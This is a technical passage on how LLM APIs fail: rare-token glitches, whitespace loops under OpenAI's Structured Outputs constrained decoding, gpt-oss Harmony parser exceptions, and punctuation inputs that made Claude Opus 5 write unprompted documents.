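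How easily the caller can notice the error depends on the task. A program that asks GPT-5 to repeat a string can compare the reply with what it sent, but one that asks for a translation has nothing to compare, and the person reading the result presumably doesn't know the original language. A filter for gambling advertisements would also have to classify strings like those in Finke's table, so GPT-5 would be least reliable on the text the filter is meant to catch.

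Finke also lists failures on Latin-script strings, though for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini rather than GPT-5. GPT-4o spelled "CHANTABILITY", the end of a word that software licences print in capitals (MERCHANTABILITY), as "Chanceability", and "\\xadder" as "hexadecimal". When Finke asked GPT-4o mini for a poem using "CHKERRQ", part of a C program, it wrote about the word "terminate". An English speaker would probably notice these errors, but they would go undetected in a program that processes thousands of files.

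### Gambling strings in tool calls from later models

No one seems to have published a repeat of Finke's experiment on a later GPT-5 version or on GPT-6. None of the ten models that Tang and colleagues tested in 2026 were from OpenAI. User reports from 2026 describe the reverse problem, in which the strings appear in the model's output without being in the prompt.

In *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, Ryan_Rosztoczy1 reported seeing these characters in OpenAI's command-line coding tool, usually when the model was about to edit a file. Another user in the thread posted a log of GPT-5.3-Codex from 20 February 2026. The model finished a normal message in Japanese and then wrote out a tool call as visible text. An Armenian word and 天天中彩票不能, a phrase about winning the lottery every day, appeared between the tool's name and its arguments. The log marks the message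 as a final answer and the task as complete, so the tool apparently never ran. *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls* describes the same problem at a company using GPT-5.4 to update insurance records.

The Armenian word means "commentary", which is also the label OpenAI uses in gpt-oss for messages that call tools. In the gpt-oss format, a control token comes immediately before the word "json", and the lottery phrase appears in that place in the log. If the newer models use a similar format and something prevented the model from writing the control token, it would have had to write a different one.

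This is speculation, but one report fits it. The developer behind *Is ChatGPT hacked?* had set the maximum number of tool calls to zero, which would give the server a reason to block such a token. GPT-5.2 then mixed lottery phrases with the name of a tool, which it kept repeating until the developer restarted the server. After removing that setting and another tool setting, the developer couldn't reproduce the problem. Another developer saw similar stray tokens after GPT-5.2's function calls at temperature 0, but never with GPT-4.1. The two models share a vocabulary, so the odd tokens alone can't be the cause.

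*Is ChatGPT hacked?* also describes a possible case of ignored input. When the developer pasted the output into ChatGPT, ChatGPT could not detect the Thai text 【อ่านข้อความเต็ม ("read the full text") until the developer deleted the opening bracket. If the bracket and the Thai words form a single token, deleting the bracket would split the text into ordinary tokens, and the case would resemble the *ertodd* tests of 2023. But OpenAI's models also use this bracket to open citations, and software that hides citations could have removed the text before ChatGPT received it.

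## OpenAI's Structured Outputs: invalid schemas and endless blank characters

In the Codex log, a tool call arrived as visible text with a lottery phrase in the middle, so no program could run it. Software that reads a model's output needs a fixed format, and OpenAI introduced Structured Outputs in August 2024 to provide one. The caller supplies a JSON Schema, which lists the fields an object must have and their types, and the server uses constrained decoding to make the reply follow the schema.

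Developers still report schema violations. Some replies lack a comma or colon, and others fill with spaces, tabs and line breaks until they hit the output limit. No one has traced either problem to a rare token. But an under-trained token can put the wrong value into valid JSON, an error that no schema check will detect.

### One field, token by token

Suppose a program wants to know who wrote a comment. Its schema requires an object with a single field, "user", whose value is a string. It forbids all other fields, as every schema for this feature must, according to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide for developers. Before each sampling step, the server works out which tokens could come next without making a valid object impossible:

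| Reply so far | What may come next | Examples of blocked tokens |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | `{` or whitespace | `Sure`, `[`, the end token |
| `{` | `"user"` or whitespace | `}`, `"name"` |
| `{"user"` | `:` or whitespace | `,` |
| `{"user":` | `"` or whitespace | `7`, `null` |
| `{"user":"` | the characters of the name, or `"` to close it | an unescaped line break |
| `{"user":"Ana"` | `}` or whitespace | `,` |
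| `{"user":"Ana"}` | the end token or whitespace | a second `{` |

The server then masks the blocked tokens, which means that it sets their probabilities to zero, and scales up the rest. If $A$ is the set of allowed tokens and $p_v$ the probability the model gave to token $v$, the new probability is

$$p'_v = \frac{p_v}{\sum_{w \in A} p_w} \quad \text{for } v \in A, \qquad p'_v = 0 \text{ otherwise}.$$

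Suppose the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.7 as its first token, with 0.2 for the opening brace, 0.05 for a line break and 0.05 for other forbidden tokens. Masking removes "Sure" and the other forbidden tokens, which raises the brace's probability to 0.8 and the line break's to 0.2.

One token may contain several JSON symbols, such as a quotation mark, a colon and another quotation mark, so the software has to check the whole text of each of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a vocabulary like o200k. It can do much of this work in advance, which may be why OpenAI warns that the first request with a new schema can take longer.

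If the mask works, the text at every step is the beginning of some valid object, but the model may not finish that object. In its launch announcement, *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, OpenAI therefore promised a valid object only when the reply contains no refusal and isn't cut short. A refusal arrives in a separate field because it wouldn't fit the caller's schema. The mask also doesn't check whether the values in the object are true. OpenAI cautions that a model will try to fit the schema even when the input is unrelated to it, and may then invent the content.

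The mask also blocks the end token until the object is complete. If a token in the prompt made the model likely to end its reply immediately, the caller would probably get an invented value or a run of whitespace instead of a blank reply. Constrained decoding could therefore hide this kind of token failure without fixing it, although nobody seems to have tested this.

### JSON mode and plain requests

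JSON mode is OpenAI's older and weaker option. It is supposed to ensure that the reply parses as JSON, but it doesn't check the reply against a schema, so `{"name": 7}` would be allowed as an answer to a request for a user name. The caller must also ask for JSON somewhere in the conversation. Otherwise, OpenAI warns, the model may write whitespace until it reaches the token limit. To prevent this, the API rejects any JSON-mode request whose text doesn't contain the word "JSON", and a caller who didn't know the rule could easily mistake the error for a problem with the prompt's content.

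The difference between the two modes matters when a developer reports bad output. In *Chat Completion responses suddenly returning malformed or inconsistent JSON*, a developer described GPT-4o replies with missing, misplaced and misspelled keys, though the same prompts had worked for almost a year. The developer was using JSON mode, which has never guaranteed any particular keys. But another user in the thread began getting truncated and invalid JSON around 20 November, and JSON mode is meant to prevent invalid JSON. Both users suspected a change on OpenAI's side. Neither had changed their prompts, so a new rare token is an unlikely explanation.

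A program can also ask for JSON in the prompt without enforcing a schema. AI4RA's *Structured-output ablation* (2026) tested this on gpt-oss-120b, which had to extract data from 28 award notices of the US National Science Foundation, with five attempts at each. The schema had 41 fields, 12 of them required. None of the replies passed strict validation. A single wrong field is enough to fail that test, so the replies may still have parsed and been useful. The result shows that a model can violate a schema every time on ordinary administrative documents, with no unusual token involved.

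### Invalid JSON in spite of the mask

OpenAI has acknowledged two periods in which Structured Outputs malfunctioned. According to OpenAI's *Invalid Structured Outputs with gpt-4o and gpt-4o-2024-08-06 models* (2024), some customers received output that broke their schemas from 10 pm Pacific time on 10 December 2024 until 11:45 pm on 12 December, almost 50 hours. A second incident, described in OpenAI's *Invalid Structured Output Responses* (2024), lasted 86 minutes on 19 December. Judging by the time stamps, about an hour passed before OpenAI announced that it was investigating, so developers had to rely on their own logs for most of that incident.

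OpenAI gave no cause in either notice. Each incident affected customers with presumably very different prompts during the same hours and ended when OpenAI deployed a fix, which suggests that the problem was in the servers or the models rather than the prompts. The second incident may also have affected JSON mode. In *Response_format=json_object returns invalid json with finish_reason=stop*, a developer dates the first invalid replies to "the 19th", apparently the day of that incident. These replies were well below the output limit and had the stop reason "stop", so they had not been cut short.

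Similar reports continued in 2026. *Structured model outputs (Responses API) returning invalid JSON 80% of the time* includes an error log from 29 March in which a reply lacked the colon after a field name. A working mask prevents this because it allows only a colon or whitespace after a field name. Either the server was not applying the mask to that part of the reply, or other software changed the text afterwards. The error occurred at character 1,359, on the first line of the reply, so it can't have followed a run of line breaks, although another user suspected a loop of blank characters.

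The trouble started when the developer gave the model a web search tool. The other user also suggested that OpenAI inserts an instruction after the search results that contradicts the schema. That could explain why the model leaned towards text that didn't fit the schema, but it wouldn't explain how forbidden text got past the mask.

A developer who posted in May 2026 about GPT-5.4 mini compared different settings, with 20 calls for each (*Responses API* (2026)):

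| Configuration | Malformed replies |
|---|---|
| File search and web search, with the file search results included in the response | 3–4 of 20 |
| The same tools, without those results in the response | about 2 of 20 |
| No tools | 0 of 20 |

The API marked the malformed replies as completed, contrary to what OpenAI promised in the launch announcement. The tools are a plausible cause, but 20 calls per setting are too few to confirm it. If tools made no difference and four of the 40 calls in the first and last rows failed at random, all four would fall in the first row about one time in 19. With three failures, all three would fall there about one time in nine.

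This comparison doesn't quite rule out a rare token either, because search tools add outside text to the prompt, and web pages and uploaded files can contain almost anything. The developer could tell the two explanations apart by pasting the same search results into a request without tools, but doesn't mention trying this.

*API Chat Completions issue* (2026), also from that May, reports that GPT-5.5 had a different problem in each of OpenAI's two main interfaces. Through Chat Completions, it wrote the fields in the wrong order, although OpenAI promises that they will follow the order in the schema. This matters when a schema puts a reasoning field before the answer field, because swapping them makes the model answer before it reasons. Through the newer Responses interface, it wrote quotation marks inside a string without escaping them. A working mask would have treated the first such quotation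 mark as the end of the string and blocked the rest of the sentence. The title of Rinat's report, *Harmony-based GPT-5 models return malformed structured outputs (SDK ≥ 1.100.2)*, suggests that message-format parsing may also cause some failures.

### How whitespace fills a reply

Endless blank characters can occur even when the mask works correctly. JSON allows any number of spaces, tabs and line breaks between symbols, so that programmers can indent it as they like. The mask therefore has to permit whitespace almost everywhere, even after a thousand line breaks in a row. In *Structured Outputs - un-minified*, a developer who kept getting such replies called this a design flaw and asked OpenAI to force the models to write JSON without optional whitespace.

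Let $q$ be the probability that another whitespace token follows once a run has started. The run reaches at least $n$ tokens with probability $q^{\,n-1}$, and its average length is

$$\frac{1}{1-q}.$$

With $q = 0.999$, a run lasts 1,000 tokens on average. If the reply reaches the output limit before the run ends, it stops there, and if the object is still open, the caller receives invalid JSON.

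| $q$ | Average run | Reaches 1,000 tokens | Reaches 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 tokens | 0.004% | practically never |
| 0.999 | 1,000 tokens | 37% | practically never |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 tokens | 90% | 4% |
| 0.99999 | 100,000 tokens | 99% | 73% |

The best-documented case, *Structured output with responses API returns tons of \n\n\n\n*, began in mid-2025. A developer using GPT-4.1 found that about one call in ten returned a correct object followed by about 100,000 blank characters, which filled the limit of 32,000 tokens. According to the table, $q = 0.999$ is far too low to produce this, so $q$ must have been above 0.9999, at least once the run was under way. That is plausible because a language model predicts each token from the text so far, and after several hundred blank tokens, another one is very likely.

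Lowering the temperature can make a run of whitespace much longer. Suppose whitespace has a probability of 0.999 and the only alternative has 0.001. At temperature 0.5, the formula given earlier raises the probability of whitespace to about 0.999999, and the average run grows from about a thousand tokens to about a million. At temperature 0, the loop never ends. The developer who complained of a design flaw was using a low temperature, which would explain why every retry failed in the same way.

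Lowering top_p can help prevent whitespace loops, but it can also stop the model from leaving one. A forum user recommended it in a March 2025 thread, *Responses API returning \t\t\n\n*, because it makes the server less likely to pick an improbable tab that starts a loop. But once whitespace has a probability of 0.999, a top_p of 0.9 excludes every other token, so the model can't leave the loop.

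### Where the whitespace begins

How much a caller can recover from such a reply depends on where the whitespace starts. In a log from the March 2025 thread, the reply is whitespace from the first character to the output limit, so there is nothing to recover. The developer had used a strict schema with GPT-4o. By the end of the developer's tests, the August 2024 version of the model failed every time. A preview of GPT-4.5 also failed, but the November 2024 version of GPT-4o worked. Both versions of GPT-4o have the same vocabulary, so they presumably received the same token IDs for the prompt. Those tokens alone therefore can't have caused the loop, and no one in the thread pointed to an unusual token.

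In other cases the loop starts in the middle of the object. *OpenAI gpt-5-mini with_structured_output returns malformed JSON filled with whitespace* describes this problem in GPT-5 mini, which a developer was using to sort users' messages by intent. The schema had only two fields, "flow" for the intent and "response" for a direct answer. One reply began with `{"flow":"hmc"` and continued with tabs and line breaks until the parser failed at line 43,114. GPT-5.4 mini and two other small models had the same problem.

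The schema suggests a possible reason. It describes the second field as only for off-topic messages. After writing a different intent, the model may well have favored closing the object, but strict schemas require every field. If the developer's library sent the schema in strict mode, the mask blocked the closing brace and left only a comma or whitespace. Suppose the model gave the brace a probability of 0.98, whitespace 0.015 and the comma 0.005. After masking, whitespace has a probability of 75%. Masking can therefore make a token the model would almost never have chosen the most likely one, which can start a loop.

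For GPT-4.1, the whitespace came after the closing brace, where the mask should allow only whitespace and the end token. OpenAI's support account acknowledged the problem in the thread and later explained that the API enforces valid JSON but doesn't automatically stop generation once the object is complete. The developer worked around this with a function in Python's JSON library that reads the first complete object and ignores the rest. The developer estimated that this solved only about half of the problem, because in some replies the JSON before the whitespace was already invalid. It also didn't reduce the cost of the wasted tokens or the delay, which another user estimated at five to ten minutes with o3 and o4-mini.

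The extra text can also be JSON. GPT-4.1 mini sometimes added further JSON objects, as if replying to messages that no user had sent, according to *Structured Output via JSON schema sometimes outputs multiple responses*. In *Structured output: JSON output is sometimes concatenated with itself*, a developer describes GPT-5 models returning the same object twice. The usage record for one such reply lists 5,718 output tokens, 1,478 of them for reasoning. That leaves 4,240 for the two copies, about twice as many as the caller needed.

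OpenAI suggested stopping generation at a closing brace followed by a line break. Another user pointed out that the server would then strip the brace from the returned text and break the JSON. Stopping at three line breaks in a row would be safer, but according to later replies in the thread, the Responses interface doesn't accept stop sequences. It also lacks the frequency penalty, a Chat Completions setting that lowers a token's score each time the model uses it. With a penalty of 0.1 per use, a token with probability 0.999 would take about 70 repeats to drop to the same score as an alternative with probability 0.001, since their scores start $\ln 999 \approx 6.9$ apart. The loops in the thread mix several whitespace tokens, each with its own count, so they would take longer to break. The penalty also applies to quotation marks and commas, and a long JSON object contains many of both.

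Users reported such loops before GPT-4.1. In December 2024, when OpenAI invited questions for its API team, a user asked about structured output replies that produced only line breaks for 90 seconds and then disconnected (*AMA on the 17th of December with OpenAI's API Team*). Another thread, *Structured output returned 138 k blank/newline characters in JSON response*, describes a run that began after part of the data, so the JSON object never closed and the parser failed. Neither report identifies a rare token.

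### Loops of ordinary words

The rules of JSON don't fully explain why models repeat themselves endlessly, because models also get stuck on common words, with or without a schema. GPT-4.1 nano filled one reply with the word "systemic" and kept adding paragraph numbers to another, most of them about five higher than the last (*Repeated Word Filling Context Window During Translation*). In April 2026, a user of the coding tool Cursor saw Claude Opus 4.6 write about a thousand tokens of "are" in its reasoning, and someone replied on the forum that this was a known problem that had also affected DeepSeek and Codex (*"are" you chewing my tokens?*). Both words are far too common to be under-trained.

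The highest failure rate for this kind of loop comes from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A developer estimated that about 30% of calls with one request used all 65,000 output tokens without returning valid JSON, usually because the model repeated a few sentences (*Gemini-2.5-flash repeats tokens until max-tokens reached in structured output*). The mask can't prevent this because a string value may contain the same sentence any number of times. A second developer reported duplicated fragments of JSON from the same model (*Gemini 2.5 Flash gets stuck in infinite token repetition*). Users of gpt-oss on Groq, a company that hosts open models, also found repetitive padding at the end of tool calls, according to one of them (*GPT-OSS is currently broken*).

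The most promising candidate for a rare token is in *Issue with GPT-4o-2024-08-06*, which describes a text field that began normally and then repeated `\u007f`, the code for an invisible "delete" character that people almost never type. Without token IDs, we can't tell whether the model produced the character itself or spelled out its code in ordinary letters and digits. Either way, the repeated text is in the output, where an under-trained token is very unlikely to appear. The report doesn't show what in the prompt, if anything, caused the repetition.

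### Valid JSON with the wrong content

A reply can pass every check on its format and still be useless. In *Model returning malformed characters in JSON response using API*, a developer extracting Brazilian addresses in JSON mode received `S\u00050` instead of "São Paulo" and `Guaruj\u00101` instead of "Guarujá". JSON can represent a character as `\u` followed by exactly four hexadecimal digits, and the correct codes for ã and á are `\u00e3` and `\u00e1`. In both values the first two digits are right and the next two are wrong, so a parser reads an invisible control character followed by a stray digit. The model probably started to write the code for the accented letter and got it wrong. The wrong characters are ordinary digits, and both results are legal strings.

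Values can also end too early. *Truncated Response Issue with Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview* describes objects that parsed correctly but contained text that broke off mid-sentence. The replies had the normal stop reason and only about 2,000 output tokens. When the developers' program retried, the text broke off at about the same place. In *Third Party API Truncates Field Content Inside Response Format*, another developer noticed that a field tended to end just after a colon, where the model was about to write a list. Without the schema, the same model wrote the list.

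The mask may be responsible for the missing lists. A list normally starts on a new line, but JSON strings can't contain a line break, only the code `\n`. If the model gives most of its probability to a real line break, the mask blocks it, and the closing quotation mark may be the most likely token left. A reply in the same thread suggests comparing the number of billed output tokens with the length of the visible text. If the billed count is much larger, the model probably wrote the list and other software lost it.

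An under-trained token can produce the same kind of failure. Suppose the comment in the one-field example is by a user named davidjl, whose name came back as "justice" in Li and colleagues' tests. The reply `{"user":"justice"}` satisfies the schema at every step. In running text, the name usually follows a space and can reach the model as the single token " davidjl". Straight after JSON's opening quotation mark there is no space, so the model has to write the name with other tokens, and for that it must know how a token it has hardly ever seen is spelled. (Even without a schema, the models that Tang and colleagues tested copied fewer than half of the sentences with failing tokens correctly.)

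Even a stricter schema can still allow the wrong user name. OpenAI's guide includes a schema in which a user name must start with @ and contain only letters, digits and underscores, but both "@justice" and "@davidjl" meet these conditions. A schema can also list up to 1,000 permitted values. If the list contains every user in the discussion, the mask rules out "justice" and any other invented name, but the model may still choose the wrong user. If it gives davidjl a probability of 0.1% and another listed name 0.9%, masking raises these to 10% and 90%, so a name that was very unlikely before masking becomes the probable answer.

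A model can also ignore its input and still return output that fits the schema. OpenAI recommends telling the model to return empty values when the input doesn't suit the task. A model that can't read the name might then return `{"user":""}`, which is also the correct answer for an anonymous comment. A program can catch an invented name by checking whether the name appears in the text sent to the model, but that check won't catch an empty value or the name of someone else in the same discussion.

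## gpt-oss: server errors when a reply cannot be parsed

With OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, a single misplaced control token can make the server's parser raise an exception. The caller may then get an error code and no reply, whereas the malformed JSON in the earlier reports did reach the caller. Where the gpt-oss reports identify the misplaced token, it is one that the models write in nearly every reply, even though the error can look like the effect of a broken token.

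### The Harmony format

The gpt-oss models read and write a format called Harmony. OpenAI warns that they will not work correctly without it, though people who use them through a hosted API don't normally see it. A reply in Harmony consists of one or more messages, each with a header and some content. Seven control tokens mark the parts:

| Control token | ID | Function |
|---|---|---|
| start | 200006 | Opens a message and its header |
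| channel | 200005 | Introduces the name of the message's channel |
| constrain | 200003 | Introduces the data type of a tool call, such as JSON |
| message | 200008 | Ends the header and begins the content |
| end | 200007 | Closes a message |
| call | 200012 | Closes a tool call and stops generation |
| return | 200002 | Closes the last message and stops generation |

Despite its name, Harmony's end token closes only a message. The return token ends the reply.

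A message's channel determines how the server handles it. The model writes its reasoning in the "analysis" channel, its answer to the user in "final" and usually its calls to the developer's functions in "commentary". The header of a tool call also names the recipient, for instance "to=functions.get_current_weather".

### A valid reply, token by token

OpenAI's guide to Harmony includes the 36 token IDs of a reply to "What is 2 + 2?" The prompt already ends with a start token and the word "assistant", so the reply begins partway through a header.

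| Position | Tokens | What the parser does |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | channel, "analysis" | Collects the header |
| 3 | message | Reads the header and switches to content |
| 4–21 | 'User asks: "What is 2 + 2?" Simple arithmetic. Provide answer.' | Collects content |
| 22 | end | Stores the first message and waits for a start token |
| 23–26 | start, "assistant", channel, "final" | Collects the next header |
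| 27 | message | Reads the header and switches to content |
| 28–35 | "2 + 2 = 4." | Collects content |
| 36 | return | Stores the second message and waits for a start token |

The right-hand column follows *encoding.rs*, the source file of OpenAI's Harmony parser, version 0.0.3. The parser is in one of three states: waiting for a start token, collecting a header or collecting content. When the reply ends, the server has two messages and can return the first as reasoning and the second as the visible answer.

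### The same reply with one token changed

Suppose the model leaves out the start token at position 23. The parser has just stored the reasoning and will accept only a start token. Instead it gets 173781, the token for "assistant", and raises the exception "Unexpected token 173781 while expecting start token 200006". The remaining tokens still contain the correct answer, but the server can't return it unless its code handles the exception.

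Code in vLLM from October 2026 does handle it. It skips any token that the parser rejects and carries on with the next. If the reply ends while the parser is still collecting a header, vLLM logs a warning and returns the collected tokens as plain text. For five small changes to the example, the two programs together would produce these results, assuming vLLM uses version 0.0.3 of the parser:

| Change to the reply | Exception from the parser | What this vLLM code returns |
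|---|---|---|
| No start token before the second message | "Unexpected token 173781 while expecting start token 200006" | Reasoning, no answer |
| No "assistant" in the second header | "message header did not contain a role" | Reasoning, no answer |
| No "final" after the second channel token | "channel marker present but no channel value found in header" | Reasoning, no answer |
| A second return token at the end | "Unexpected token 200002 while expecting start token 200006" | The full reply |
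| Reply stops after the first "analysis" | "Unexpected EOS while waiting for message header to complete" | The unfinished header as the answer |

In the first three cases, recovery turns an API error into an empty output. After the exception, the parser looks for another start token and finds none, so vLLM skips the rest of the reply, including "2 + 2 = 4." vLLM logs its warning only when a reply ends inside a header, so it logs none here. A caller who looks only at the visible text sees a successful request with a blank answer, which is harder to diagnose than an exception that includes the token.

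### Reports of an extra return token and an unfinished header

The fourth exception in the table appears word for word in *HarmonyError*, a post on vLLM's forum. Its author kept getting the error while running vLLM's benchmark program. The log shows that the parser got a return token when it needed a start token, but it doesn't include the preceding tokens or a status code. The error occurred while vLLM was streaming the reply, and HTTP sends the status code before the body, so the caller had probably already received a success code.

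According to a reply in the thread, apparently from an automated helper, a faulty chat template is to blame, especially after fine-tuning. The benchmark could also be responsible, though this is a guess because the post doesn't include the command. Benchmark programs can make a server ignore the end token so that all replies have the same length. The model would then have to continue after its return token, and might well write another one. The October code would skip the extra token.

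The fifth exception appears in *Structured ouput with gpt-oss-120b*, on the forum of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing and running models. A developer using Hugging Face's sample code for structured output received status 400 with the message "Failed to format non-streaming choice", followed by the parser's text. The error message doesn't include the raw tokens.

Judging by the parser's code, the server may have applied constrained decoding from the first token, so the model could write only JSON and not the message token that ends the header. The parser would then have treated the entire JSON object as an unfinished header. vLLM's October code avoids this by letting the model reason freely and enforcing the schema only inside the final message.

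### An extra channel token in a tool call

The best-documented fault is a channel token that appears twice in one header. eous (2026), in *[Bugfix] Sanitize malformed tool call recipients in Harmony parser*, proposed a change to vLLM because gpt-oss-20b sometimes followed "to=functions.bash" with a channel token and "commentary" instead of a constrain token and "json".

The parser removes the first channel token and its value from the header but leaves the second, so the function's name becomes "bash" with a channel marker and "commentary" attached. Instead of an exception, the caller receives a tool call for a function that doesn't exist. The proposed fix cuts the name off at the marker. According to eous, it reduced the failure rate from about 35% to 0%, but the proposal doesn't include the number of calls measured, and its test plan and results sections are blank.

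The same extra token has other effects elsewhere in the header. According to the version 0.0.3 code, the parser raises "unexpected tokens remaining in message header" if the first header of a reply contains "analysis", then a second channel token with "commentary", and then a recipient and a data type. In a later header, which starts with "assistant", the parser would read "assistant" and the extra token together as the name of a tool. vLLM's October code ignores messages from tools in a reply, so the call would disappear.

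bbrowning's *Strip duplicate channel markers from message headers* proposes changing the parser itself to keep the first channel name and delete any others. Another user tried it and still got errors from badly parsed tool calls. As of March 2026, neither this proposal nor the one for vLLM had been merged. Meanwhile, eous had given up on the patch and retrained gpt-oss-20b to use tools better. vLLM's October code has a similar repair for function names, but only for a stray constrain token.

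In the discussion under eous's proposal, bbrowning reports regularly seeing the fault with gpt-oss-20b in long conversations with many tool calls, often only after ten or more turns. bbrowning found gpt-oss-120b far less prone to it. The two models share a vocabulary, and every reply that follows the format contains the channel token. The failures therefore depend on model size and conversation length, which suggests that the smaller model loses track of the format.

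Badly built prompts can have the same effect. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* warns providers that a prompt in the wrong format can cause "cascading generation issues" and, at the least, worse tool calls. However, bbrowning saw no sign of a faulty prompt in the long conversations.

### Two ways a rare token could cause an exception

No published report shows a rare token in ordinary text causing a server error by itself, but the parser's code makes this possible in at least two ways.

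First, a token in the prompt might make the model end its reply immediately, as 頃 may have done with GPT-4o. Most servers would return a blank reply. But a gpt-oss reply starts inside a header, where the parser doesn't check for a return token. The parser adds the token to the header, reaches the end of the reply, and raises "Unexpected EOS while waiting for message header to complete", so the API would return an error instead of a blank reply.

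The other possibility is a rare token in the reply. In the log from GPT-5.3-Codex, a lottery phrase appeared where gpt-oss would write a constrain token. If gpt-oss did this in the header of a tool call and attached the phrase directly to "json", the parser would accept the whole string as the data type, and vLLM would still return the tool call with the right function name. If there were a space between them, the parser would take "json" as the data type and the lottery phrase as the recipient, then raise an exception because the real recipient would be left over.

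No gpt-oss user seems to have reported either sequence. To show that a rare token was responsible, a report would need the raw token IDs and the result of running the same prompt without that token. None of the reports above includes both.

### Control-token text in a prompt

Control tokens can also cause an error before the model runs. By default, OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, raises an exception when the text to be encoded contains the written form of a control token. A tutorial on chat templates or a pasted server log can easily contain one. The developer must then choose whether to encode that string as a control token or as ordinary text.

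Many programs use tiktoken to count tokens before they send a request. The exception then occurs on the caller's computer and the API never receives the request, so there is no status code. If a server uses the library in the same way, it may catch the exception and report bad input with a code in the 400s, or fail with a 500 if nothing catches it.

Harmony avoids the problem by encoding all message text with a tiktoken function that ignores control tokens. If a user types the written form of the return token, the model receives it as several ordinary tokens, so it causes neither an error nor an early end. Servers that build the prompt as one long text and then tokenize it lack this protection unless their developers add it.

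A request to quote a marker may still cause an error or cut the reply short. DeepSeek's reasoning model wrote real control tokens when users asked it to think about them. If gpt-oss wrote a real end token in the middle of a sentence and then continued the sentence, the parser would raise an exception because the next token was not a start token. If it wrote a real return token, the reply would stop there.

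### Bytes that do not form text

Some tokens contain only part of a character, so a program that decodes a reply as it arrives must wait until it has the complete character.

In the content of a message, the Harmony parser holds back tokens that don't decode and tries again each time a new token arrives. This works for a character that is incomplete. But if the bytes can never form valid text, every later attempt fails because the parser decodes them together with whatever follows. When the message ends, the parser discards everything it has held back.

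Token 20373 in the gpt-oss vocabulary appears to be 澳门 (Macau) without its first byte. If the model writes that byte as the preceding token, the two decode correctly. If it writes "2 + 2 = ", then token 20373, then "4.", the parser returns "2 + 2 = " and drops the rest. If an answer started with this token, the reply would be blank but have a success code. The token's short embedding suggests that the model hardly saw it in training, so the model is unlikely to write it, and no one has reported this failure. In a header, undecodable bytes instead raise the exception "could not decode header".

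Other decoders handle incomplete characters differently from Harmony. *splintr 0.9.1*, a small tokenizer library, replaces an incomplete character at the end of a text with �, the Unicode replacement character. *oxibonsai-tokenizer 0.1.4* has a strict mode that returns an error instead. If a reply hits its length limit partway through an emoji, it would lack the emoji with Harmony, but could end in � with splintr or cause an exception with oxibonsai-tokenizer in strict mode.

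### Client errors and server errors

In every gpt-oss report that includes an HTTP status code, the code is 400. Codes in the 400s are client errors, meaning that something is wrong with the request, and codes in the 500s are server errors. By that rule, a reply that the server can't parse should count as a server error, since the caller did nothing wrong.

Two cases besides the Hugging Face one come from Groq. In *Tool calling errors on both gpt oss models*, a developer asked gpt-oss-120b to "Add 3 and 5" with a tool and got status 400 with the message "Tool call validation failed". In *I am receiving 400 GPT-OSS-20b structured output*, gpt-oss-20b failed to write valid JSON in strict mode. Groq labelled this an "invalid_request_error" and told the developer to adjust the prompt. Groq's checks rejected the replies in both cases, so these errors are not evidence that the Harmony parser failed.

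The status code matters because many programs automatically retry after a 500 but not after a 400. A retry might have worked, since a misplaced control token may not occur again on a second attempt. The server that failed on GLM-5.2's unexpected control tokens returned a 500, so similar faults can produce either code.

| Event | What the caller gets |
|---|---|
| Control-token text, tiktoken's default setting | An exception in the caller's own program; on a server, a client or server error depending on its error handling |
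| Control-token text, encoded by Harmony | No error |
| Control token out of place in a gpt-oss reply | Client error in the one case with a status code; otherwise an error during streaming, a wrong function name or a blank answer |
| Invalid bytes in a gpt-oss header | An exception, which may become a client or server error |
| Invalid bytes in a gpt-oss answer | A success code, with the rest of the answer missing |
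| Reply cut off within a character | A missing character, a replacement character or an exception |

Some gpt-oss failures don't produce an error. *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent* describes a model on Azure whose tool call was returned as the final answer, with the Harmony markers visible in the text.

A server usually returns 429 when a caller sends too many requests and 503 when it has no capacity. These errors normally depend on traffic rather than on the text of the prompt, and the same request can succeed a minute later. A 504 means that an intermediate server stopped waiting for a reply. Time-outs are harder to interpret because they may come from a busy server or from a whitespace loop, which can keep a request open for minutes. Some of the GLM-5.2 requests hung until the caller gave up.

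## Claude Opus 5 in July 2026: punctuation treated as an unfinished document

The gpt-oss errors came from common control tokens in the wrong place. In late July 2026, users of Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had released a few days earlier, found that common punctuation could cause trouble too. When they sent only three dashes, Opus 5 sometimes replied with a question about what they wanted, but often it wrote an essay, a short story or a technical specification. It returned no visible text in response to one short heading.

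*What Claude Saw Below* (Nicholls, 2026) dates the first reports to 27 July. One X user posted replies from Opus 5 that began with a bare colon, as if finishing somebody else's sentence, and blamed a divider typed as three spaced dashes. A hobbyist then tried three unspaced dashes on Amazon Bedrock, a service that runs models from several companies, and got a 10,601-character story about a woman named Marisol. The next day the hobbyist had Claude make 649 calls through Bedrock and 720 through Anthropic's own API. *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (Austin's Nerdy Things, 2026) describes the results.

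A second trigger, "see the below —", spread from 29 July. The LessWrong post *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026) puts the dash on a line of its own. One commenter got only normal replies until someone suggested a different dash character, after which about 70% of attempts worked. Another failed more than 30 times on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, but succeeded through the API. Users could also steer the result. For example, "see the math proof below" produced a proof, though usually a bad one.

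Nicholls's first attempt returned a sensible reply that no file, text or image had arrived. The second produced an accurate short biography of Nicholls's late father, who had edited an encyclopedia of science fiction. Later replies included a journal's rejection letter for a study that Nicholls never ran and a request to rewrite a story about a duck.

Replies like the duck request led some users to suspect they were seeing other people's prompts. Nicholls can't disprove this but considers it very unlikely. The supposed user messages were full of Claude's own favourite phrases, and the personal details matched the notes about Nicholls that claude.ai saves and adds to each prompt. A model trained on many user messages can also write one without copying any of them.

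### Which inputs produced a document

The blogger first checked whether any meaningless input would do. It took 72 calls on Bedrock to compare these:

| Input | Mean output tokens | Blogger's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `##` | 1,849 | Triggers |
| `----------` | 1,399 | Triggers |
| `---` | 1,326 | Triggers |
| `___` | 666 | Triggers |
| `===` | 464 | Triggers |
| `***` | 254 | Triggers |
| `<hr>`, `<hr/>`, `...`, `1.`, `>` or a vertical bar | 84–223 | Does not trigger |
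| `--` | 96 | Does not trigger (says the message looks empty) |
| `-` | 91 | Does not trigger |
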